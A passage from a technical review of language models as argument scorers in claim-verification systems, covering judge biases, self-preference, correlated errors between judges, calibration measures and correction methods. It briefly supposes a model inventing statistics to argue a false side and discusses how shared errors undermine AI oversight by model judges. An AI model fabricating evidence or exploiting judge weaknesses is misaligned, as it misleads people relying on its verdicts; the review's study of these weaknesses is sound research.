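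Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" passages in ten ways, with the added words "Thanks for reading!" as a control. Six edits changed style or apparent credibility by making the passage more confident, technical or objective, or by adding scientific references, contact details or background information. Compared with the control, these edits mostly left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. The other four made the passage more obviously relevant to the question and raised the win rate substantially. Even an opening line naming the question helped, although it added no evidence. One of the four is a less fair test of relevance because it inserted a sentence stating the passage's answer outright.

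The models' 1-to-5 ratings of single passages had little relation to the win rates. The rating prompt was about the source's credibility and left out the question, while the win rates depended heavily on relevance to the question. The result therefore may not apply to ArgLLM and MArgE, though they also rate one argument at a time. ArgLLM's scorer, for example, is given the statement that the argument supports or attacks.

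### Statistics, citations and sources

Later experiments found that signs of rigour can move models a great deal. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a customer retention rate. Only the presentation of one source's message varied. They measured that source's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

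In one case, the other sources put retention at about 82%, while an analyst reported 49% with a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the margin as suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52–55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

The table shows the influence of a source that nobody else in the thread agreed with. A description of a plausible method accounted for most of that influence. Adding valid statistics increased it further, and adding statistically impossible ones increased it about 74% as much as valid ones did. The table's last two columns are for a prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make.

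| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting makes models more sceptical in general rather than more discerning. Their figures seem to show some of both, since the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models. Prompting is still a limited remedy, because whoever writes the checklist has to know the flaw in advance.

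When the models reviewed the same retention claim alone, they identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, but none identified a subtler flaw in a marketing claim more than 23% of the time. Scoring arguments separately, as ArgLLM does, may therefore help with blatant errors. However, the review prompt asked specifically about statistics, and the models also criticised every valid claim when given that prompt.

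Citations had a less predictable effect. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) added real or fabricated citations to true and false claims and counted how often seven models then gave a factually wrong response. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims for every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they lowered it by 7 to 14 points for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but raised it by up to 5 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

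For Llama, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, this pattern would appear if a citation made the model more likely to reject any claim, true or false. The model would then be stricter rather than deferring to authority. For Gemma and Phi, errors rose on both kinds of claim, so the citations made these models worse at telling true claims from false ones. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, which is a fair reason for some doubt.

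The named source of a claim can affect whether a model chooses it over an equally plausible alternative. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) had 13 open models choose between conflicting details about fictional people, places and organisations. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference.

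Models differ even more in how they use a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, swapped the records of two disagreeing sources and measured the change in the model's choices. The swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0, though both models identified the more reliable source at least 99.5% of the time. The order of the reports, which should not matter, shifted choices by 44 points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol. Testing whether a scorer can recognise good evidence is therefore a poor way to tell whether its scores depend on that evidence.

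### Length, tone and reputation

The most direct measurements of these effects in scale points come from answers to benchmark questions rather than arguments. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made favourable and unfavourable changes to the presentation of answers to 4,500 questions, and seven models rated the results from 1 to 10. The table gives the average changes in rating for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the more easily influenced judges. The last column shows each change divided by the nine-point range, for comparison with base scores.

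| Change to the answer | Points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly longer text, same meaning | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Academic-style citation | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| More neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 | +0.02 |
| Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.78 | +0.09 |
| Note that most reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| Note that most reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 | −0.17 |
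| Label naming an outdated model as author | −0.38 | −0.04 |

Across the seven judges, unfavourable changes lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable ones raised them by only 0.02 to 0.24. The favourable average leaves out the two changes that backfired, including praise from reviewers. For GPT-4o mini, the scorer in MArgE, the average drop was 0.69 and the average gain 0.10. Not all of this is clearly bias, since a lower score would be reasonable if 87% of reviewers really found an answer unhelpful.

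Length appears to matter more in persuasion than in this test. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the length of a reply was the strongest positive predictor of judged persuasion, with odds ratios of 1.46 for people and 1.36 for models. A ratio of 1.36 raises a probability of 50% to about 58%. But these replies also differed in content, and longer ones may contain more reasons. Because people also tend to find longer replies more persuasive, checking a model's ratings against theirs would not expose this tendency. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), one of four model judges showed no length bias.

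The evidence on confident tone is mixed. Wan and colleagues found no benefit from rewriting text in a confident tone, whereas *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) suggests that a casual, assertive objection from a user can sway a model more than explicit reasoning. Most models in that study were also more likely to accept a counterargument when it came as a user's reply than when they compared the two positions as a neutral judge. A scorer in an argument graph is closer to the neutral judge, so results from conversations probably overstate how much a confident tone would affect its scores.

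Substance also affects how models judge arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as advocates before model judges in legal cases. In all eight pairings, the advocate with a summary of the arguments from the original case won more often.

### A style effect that reverses a verdict

Suppose a true claim has its own score fixed at 0.5, with one supporting argument that should score 0.70 and one attacking argument that should score 0.65. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.525, so the verdict is true. Now suppose the supporting argument is presented in a way that lowers its score by 0.69 points on the ten-point scale, the average drop for GPT-4o mini. That is about 0.08 of the range, so the supporting argument scores 0.62. The claim drops to 0.485 and the verdict becomes false.

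If both arguments have the feature, they score 0.62 and 0.57, the bias cancels, and the claim returns to 0.525. The bias may not cancel when one side has more arguments or when a score reaches the end of the scale.

A bias does not cancel out if it favors a feature more common on the false side. Suppose the scorer instead adds 0.08 for precise-looking statistics, and only the attacker has one, invented by the model that wrote it. The attacker rises to 0.73 and the claim again falls to 0.485. This could plausibly happen in ArgLLM, which asks for arguments on both sides whether or not the claim is true. A model arguing for the false side has less genuine evidence to draw on, so it may invent more. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. A bias toward a feature more common on the true side would improve the verdicts, although the scorer would still be rewarding presentation.

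### Wording of the prompt

Changing the scoring prompt can also change the score of an unchanged argument. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges evaluated ten questions 20 times each under two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed for several questions. The sample was small, but *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports score shifts on material from four benchmarks when the prompt listed the scoring criteria in another order, used different labels for the scores or included different reference answers.

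*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts changed far more when the prompt asserted that a fault was present than when it asked the judge to check for one. On four of five datasets, asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than asserting success.

ArgLLM scores every argument with nearly the same prompt, so much of the effect of the prompt's wording should cancel when there is one argument on each side. But the prompt has two versions, one about whether an argument makes a compelling case *for* the statement and one about whether it makes a compelling case *against* it. If the "against" version produced scores 0.04 higher on average, every claim would be at the same small disadvantage, and supporting arguments that should win by less than 0.04 would tend to lose. The claim's own score comes from a separate prompt, so the effect of that prompt's wording does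 not cancel.

### Authorship

Because ArgLLM scores its own arguments, it matters whether models favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other models. All three favoured their own. For any two of the models, the rates at which each preferred its own summary to the other's added up to more than 100%. If the two models had agreed on which summaries were better, the rates would have added up to exactly 100%.

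The bias was less clear when the models rated single summaries from 1 to 5, which is closer to what ArgLLM does. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed some self-preference, while Llama 2 rated summaries from every source similarly. In the pairwise comparisons, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders.

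Models may prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and when further training made models better at this, their self-preference grew in proportion. Swapping the author labels on the summaries reversed GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's preferences on one of the two sets of articles, but made no clear difference on the other.

A judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own work and others' work, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's work among the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes to correct for differences in quality by subtracting a trusted reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer.

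*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even after allowing for the answer's position and each judge's general generosity. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding authorship offers little protection against it.

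This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that self-preference vanished for unlabelled sets of story constraints, and with the control in which uncertainty accounted for most of it. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. A model that has learned a wrong medical fact will tend to repeat it in its answer and then score that answer highly, without recognising the text as its own. An outside panel would count this as self-preference. The cause matters little for claim verification, because a false argument gets a high score either way.

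A model's rating of a text can depend more on the stated author than on the real one. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 opinion statements, with no author label and with nine different labels. The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement by about 6 percentage points compared with no label, and by 24 points on international politics. For one statement supporting Taiwan's independence, its agreement fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". ArgLLM's arguments carry no author label, but a system that retrieved arguments from named sources could show this bias.

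### Shared mistakes

An outside scorer doesn't rate its own text, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with answers from 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%. These random baselines are somewhat low, because even models with nothing in common would tend to pick the more tempting wrong answers.

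When two models were both wrong, having the same developer raised their agreement by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, so choosing a scorer from another company removes only a small part of this agreement. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even across companies. They make fewer mistakes overall, so a strong scorer should still catch more errors than a weak one, but when it misses an error, another strong model is more likely to miss it too.

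Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. MArgE's outside scorer is also stronger than the models it rates, so it may accept a false argument that rests on a misconception it shares with them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

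similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 would then give a similarity of (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

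Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen 7B).

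Using several scorers helps less than their number suggests. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, then n judges provide about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would almost never all fail together. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth 3.51. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors, so a designer would have to measure the correlation between particular scorers on claims with known answers.

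## Calibration against known truth

Researchers can check a model's confidence in the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" against a dataset's true-or-false label. People can rate the strength of an argument for that claim, but there is no known correct rating to check a score against. Researchers therefore have to decide what a scorer's 0.8 is supposed to describe before they can ask whether it is accurate.

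### What a score of 0.8 could mean

The score could be the probability that the argument's statements are true, that the argument is valid (in the loose sense that its statements would establish the claim if true), or that the claim is true given the argument.

The invented argument about Kepler, that a royal decree of 1620 outlawed all his books in Spain, shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the decree existed. A real decree would all but settle the question, so the argument's validity is about 0.99. To estimate the probability of the claim, the assessor must also consider a ban by some other means. If the chance of that is 40%, the claim's probability is

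0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.459

The right score for the same argument is therefore 0.10, 0.99 or 0.46. The 0.46 depends mostly on beliefs about Spanish censorship that are unrelated to the decree. It would drop to 0.14 if the chance of another kind of ban were 5%.

In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken uses "inferential strength" to mean how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, leaving other arguments aside. He observes that argument graphs increasingly treat arguments as statements that can be true or false, and he urges designers to specify which interpretation and which kind of strength they mean. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) gives an example of two arguments whose shared premise is equally certain but whose inferences differ in strength. "Tweety is a bird" guarantees that Tweety is an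 animal but only makes it likely that Tweety can fly, since Tweety might be a penguin. Researchers have no standard way to combine a premise's certainty and an inference's strength into one starting score.

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) formalizes the probability of a claim given an argument, leaving out the assessor's earlier beliefs. It defines an argument's strength as the logarithm of the odds that the argument would produce for someone who began undecided. An argument that takes such a person to a probability of 0.9515 has a strength of log(0.9515/0.0485) = 2.98. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a strength of 1.39, a score of 0.5 to zero, and any lower score to evidence against the claim. If a true-or-false claim starts at even odds, the resulting odds equal the likelihood ratio.

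Current scoring prompts do not isolate any one of these three meanings. The prompts in ArgLLM and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* combine them in one percentage, while MArgE uses ratings of persuasiveness, which is different from all three.

### Two measures of error

Expected calibration error groups scores into bins, usually of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of claims that are true. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more claims:

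expected calibration error = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average score|

The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Take ten invented claims, six of them true:

| Score | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap | Total squared error |
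|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.12. In the top row, each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error and the false one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total over all ten claims is 2.24, so the Brier score is 0.224.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) directly measures whether true claims tend to get higher scores than false ones, which the previous two measures do not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The next table compares the scorer above with two others on the same ten claims. The last column is the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

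| Scorer | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the table above | 0.12 | 0.224 | 0.69 | 70% |
| 0.60 for every claim | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.55 if true, 0.45 if false | 0.45 | 0.203 | 1.00 | 100% |

The scorer with no calibration error gives every claim the same score, so it can't tell claims apart. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this weakness of constant scores. The scorer with the largest calibration error gets every verdict right. The Brier score ranks these three scorers sensibly because it penalises both poor calibration and poor separation, but a single Brier score doesn't show which of the two made it worse.

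Calibration error also depends on how the scores are binned. With two bins, one on each side of 0.5, the first scorer's error drops from 0.12 to 0.08 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### Tests on factual claims

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write 500 short biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They split each answer into separate claims and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check them against Wikipedia. One method they tested was asking for a stated confidence in each claim, which is close to how ArgLLM estimates the claim's own score.

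The calibration error of stated confidence for single claims ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 across the ten combinations of model and dataset. For whole sentences, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. Sentences contained four to seven claims on average, and the grader accepted 35 to 58% of sentences, compared with 65 to 79% of claims. A short argument probably falls between a single claim and one of these sentences.

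The AUROC for single claims was only 0.58 to 0.69. The table compares the Brier scores of stated confidence with p(1 − p), the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, p.

| Model | Biographies, stated | Biographies, constant | Science and geography, stated | Science and geography, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
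| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Stated confidence did worse than the constant in seven cases and about equally well in the other three. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model's overall accuracy is not known in advance. Llama 4 had the lowest calibration error, 0.06 on science and geography, largely because its average confidence was close to the share of its claims that were right. Its AUROC there was 0.63.

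Better results came from checking whether ten other answers to the same prompt implied the claim. This method had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79 and a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.17. The labels are imperfect, and when GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89 to 92% of claims.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals to estimate whether a model's verdict on a claim is right. Certainty is the gap between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", or 1 if its two most likely next words indicate the same verdict. For consistency, the model explains the claim twice, first assuming it is true and then assuming it is false, and a second model estimates how much the explanations contradict each other. A model that knows the capital of Australia should mention Canberra both times.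 The combined score is high only if certainty and consistency are both high.

They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 187 scientific claims (SciFact), claims written by language models (FELM) and 190 claims that each take several pieces of evidence to check (HoVER). These are the calibration errors, averaged over the five models:

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Certainty | Consistency | Combined |
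|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| FELM | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| HoVER | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The combined score beat stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Consistency alone had a lower error than the combined score in nine of the 15, though Wang and colleagues credit the combination for the improvement. The combined score's errors were still large, from 0.13 to 0.33. A model that has firmly learned a myth as fact may repeat it under both assumptions, which would count as consistent.

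Wang and colleagues then used the two signals to decide when and how to search for evidence. With GPT-4o on HoVER, their system reached an F1 of 0.76 on false claims and 0.52 on true claims, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the best of four existing fact-checkers. Some of the gain may come from the new search methods, but the signals also outperformed stated confidence when both used the same search module.

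Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, also split answers into claims. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in repeated answers, by a separate check of the claim, or by a mixture of the two. They tested six models on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.090 with an ordinary prompt to 0.006, but its Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.208 and its AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623, so the new scores were worse at separating correct from incorrect. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary prompt produced one score per answer rather than one per claim. Calibration error rose for two smaller models, from 0.046 to 0.200 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.044 to 0.123 for Mistral 7B.

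GPT-4o's calibration error on TruthfulQA was 0.412, which Abbasli and colleagues attribute to confident answers based on false premises. Their other figures seem to contradict that explanation. The error rate among answers above a confidence cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs, was only 0.002. If nearly all the answers counted as correct, the calibration error came from too little confidence.

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) let the system decline to answer. GPT-5.4 could search the web, search academic papers or run code, then had to call each of 95 claims confirmed, refuted or uncertain. It answered 89 and got 87 right, or 97.8%. The same model with a plain web search answered all 95 and got 93 right, so declining six claims did not reduce the number of errors. Plain search also had a lower calibration error (0.010 against 0.051) and a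 lower Brier score (0.021 against 0.039). The scoring rules penalise uncertain verdicts, but the Brier score for the 89 answered claims alone works out at 0.024, which is still higher than plain search's.

Errors this small are weak evidence about calibration, because a model that is right 97% of the time can look well calibrated by always being confident. Harder questions test calibration better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the lowest Brier score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence.

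### Temperature and Platt scaling

If a scorer is regularly overconfident, its users can correct the scores afterwards. Temperature scaling takes three steps:

1. Convert the score c to log odds, log(c / (1 − c)).
2. Divide by a fixed number T, the temperature.
3. Convert the result back to a probability.

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. (This correction doesn't change the temperature at which the model generates text.) With T = 2, the odds for a score of 0.9 fall from 9 to their square root, 3, so the score becomes 0.75. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and 0.2 becomes 0.33. For the ten invented claims, using T = 2 lowers the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.035 and the Brier score from 0.224 to 0.212. In practice, researchers choose T to minimise the error on a set of labelled examples.

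Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If only 40% of the claims scored 0.6 are true, no positive T will fix that. Platt scaling adds a second number, b:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

With a = 1 and b = −0.81, every score's odds shrink to four ninths, so 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.8. Including b can matter a lot. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling, which has no b, raised the calibration error by up to 0.19.

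Both methods keep scores in the same order as long as *a* is positive, which it was for all 22 model-task pairs in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). So neither can improve how well a scorer separates true claims from false ones. In the tests by Abbasli and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of only 0.013 on TriviaQA after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing.

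In an argument graph with one argument on each side and the claim's own score at 0.5, applying the same correction to both arguments cannot change the verdict, because their order stays the same. The correction can change the verdict in larger graphs. Suppose a claim has one supporter at 0.9 and three attackers at 0.5. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.51, so the verdict is true. With T = 2, the supporter drops to 0.75 while the attackers stay at 0.5, and the claim falls to 0.44, which makes the verdict false.

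Correcting the claim's own score would give the arguments more influence. With T = 2, the Kepler claim would start at 0.60 instead of about 0.7, and the attacking argument could reverse the verdict with a lead of 0.17 instead of 0.29.

### Using a correction on new material

According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), corrected scores should stay reliable on new data only if the data resemble the examples used for fitting. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested what happens when they don't. They scored a model's answers to maths questions by the average probability it gave to the words or digits in each answer. A correction often needed only 50 labelled examples to work well when it was fitted and tested on the same kind of question.

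They then fitted temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on one set of questions and reused them on other sets. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and GSMHard is a harder set. A minus sign in the table means that the reused temperature reduced the calibration error.

| Fitted on | Used on | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.213 |
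| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.318 |

Llama was right on 35% of the hard questions and 82% of the easier ones, so a correction that suited the hard set made its scores far too low on the easier set. The worst failure came from using one model's correction on another. Llama's error on GSM8K was 0.166 without any correction and about 0.82 with Qwen's temperature. The same could happen in MArgE if a correction fitted to GPT-4o mini were kept after that model was replaced.

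In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a Platt correction fitted on any one of three datasets still lowered the error on the other two, although the figures are for a larger system that includes the correction. Bouchard and colleagues tested a simpler adjustment, the threshold score above which a system accepts a claim, and concluded that it transfers well between their two datasets if the scoring method stays the same. But when they scored Llama 4's claims by checking them against its other answers, a threshold chosen on the science and geography questions gave an F1 of 0.812 on biographies, about the same as accepting every claim would have given. A threshold chosen on biographies gave 0.840.

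None of these experiments applied a correction fitted on one version of a model to the next version. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, the average score differed between the older and newer model in all five pairs, so a correction would probably need refitting after an upgrade.

### From claims to argument weights

These results apply most directly to the claim's own score, because when ArgLLM or MArgE estimates that score, the model is rating a factual claim, much as it does in the calibration tests.

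Which evidence applies to the arguments' scores depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If a score is the probability that the argument's statements are true, researchers could split each argument into claims and label each one true or false, as Bouchard and colleagues did with biographies. Their results suggest that stated confidence would be a weak guide to whether the claims are true. If a score measures validity, the tests on factual claims have almost no bearing on it, because a model can correctly judge that a statement is true without noticing that it is irrelevant.

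If a score is the probability of the claim given the argument, labels for the claims are enough to test it. Researchers could collect supporting arguments scored near 0.8 for many claims and check whether about 80% of those claims are true. None of the four studies of factual claims did this. The test would also need a dataset with equal numbers of true and false claims, or some other way to account for the balance. If 80% of the claims were true, a scorer could give every supporting argument 0.8 and every attacking argument 0.2, regardless of content, and be perfectly calibrated. With one argument on each side and the claim's own score at 0.5, DF-QuAD would then give every claim a final strength of 0.8. The system would classify every claim as true and be right 80% of the time, so its final strengths would be perfectly calibrated too.

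Final strengths can be miscalibrated even if the argument scores are informative and well calibrated. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a single supporting argument justifies a probability of 0.8, but DF-QuAD returns 0.90. Two independent arguments of that strength justify 0.94, and DF-QuAD returns 0.98. The verdict is the same either way, but anyone who read the final strength as a probability would be overconfident. A Brier score computed from final strengths, like those reported for ArgLLM in the next section, therefore reflects the formula's errors as well as the scorer's.

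## Verification experiments that replace or remove the scores

Human ratings and calibration are indirect evidence about a verifier, because a scorer could do badly on both and still give the correct side the higher score. A more direct test is to change where the scores come from and see how the verdicts change. The original tests of ArgLLM and MArgE, and a later study that tried four scoring methods in ArgLLM, allow such comparisons. All three studies come from one group at Imperial College London.

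### ArgLLM with a neutral claim

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three datasets: StrategyClaim, TruthfulClaim (adapted from TruthfulQA) and MedClaim, which is drawn from medical board exams and includes background on each case. Each test set has 250 true and 250 false claims, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. They ran seven models on all three datasets and GPT-4o only on MedClaim, for a total of 22 combinations of model and dataset.

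In the table, "claim rated alone" is the baseline without arguments. The last column averages the 22 combinations.

| Method | GPT-4o mini, Truthful | GPT-4o mini, Strategy | GPT-4o mini, Med | GPT-4o, Med | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.673 |
| Chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.689 |
| Claim rated alone | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.664 |
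| Claim at 0.5, two arguments | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.610 |
| Claim at 0.5, six arguments | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.622 |
| Claim rated, two arguments | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.667 |
| Claim rated, six arguments | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.660 |

The version with the claim at 0.5 and two arguments is the cleanest test of the argument scores, because only their order affects the verdict. Ties count as "false", which is right for half of a balanced dataset. If ties are equally common among true and false claims,

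accuracy = share of claims where the correct side scores higher + half the share of ties

GPT-4o mini's 0.62 on MedClaim could mean that the correct side scored higher for 52% of claims, the wrong side scored higher for 28%, and the two sides tied for 20%.

The scores carry some information, since none of the 22 accuracies is below 0.50 and GPT-4o reaches 0.74. But in 21 of the 22 combinations, the same model was more accurate when asked directly whether the claim was true. On medical claims, GPT-4o was 11 percentage points less accurate when it argued both sides and scored the arguments than when it was asked directly.

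That loss could have occurred because the model wrote an equally good argument for the wrong side, or because it didn't give the better argument a higher score. Freedman and colleagues used the same model to write and score the arguments, so their results can't separate these explanations. The scorer is also given the claim. If the model would call the claim false when asked directly, it may score the supporting argument lower for that reason, and the argument scores would then be a noisy copy of its direct answer.

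### Missing arguments

All this assumes that both arguments exist, but ArgLLM's writing prompt lets the model answer "N/A" instead. The prompt mistakenly asks for an argument only if there is a non-zero probability that the claim is *true*, even when the model is supposed to attack the claim. A model that gives the claim zero probability of being true could therefore answer "N/A" instead of attacking it.

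Freedman and colleagues do not explain how the software scores an "N/A". If it drops the argument, that side counts as 0. A claim with neither argument then stays at 0.5 and is judged false, which could be correct even though nothing was scored. A claim with only a supporting argument is judged true, however weak that argument is. The mistake could therefore have raised or lowered the accuracies.

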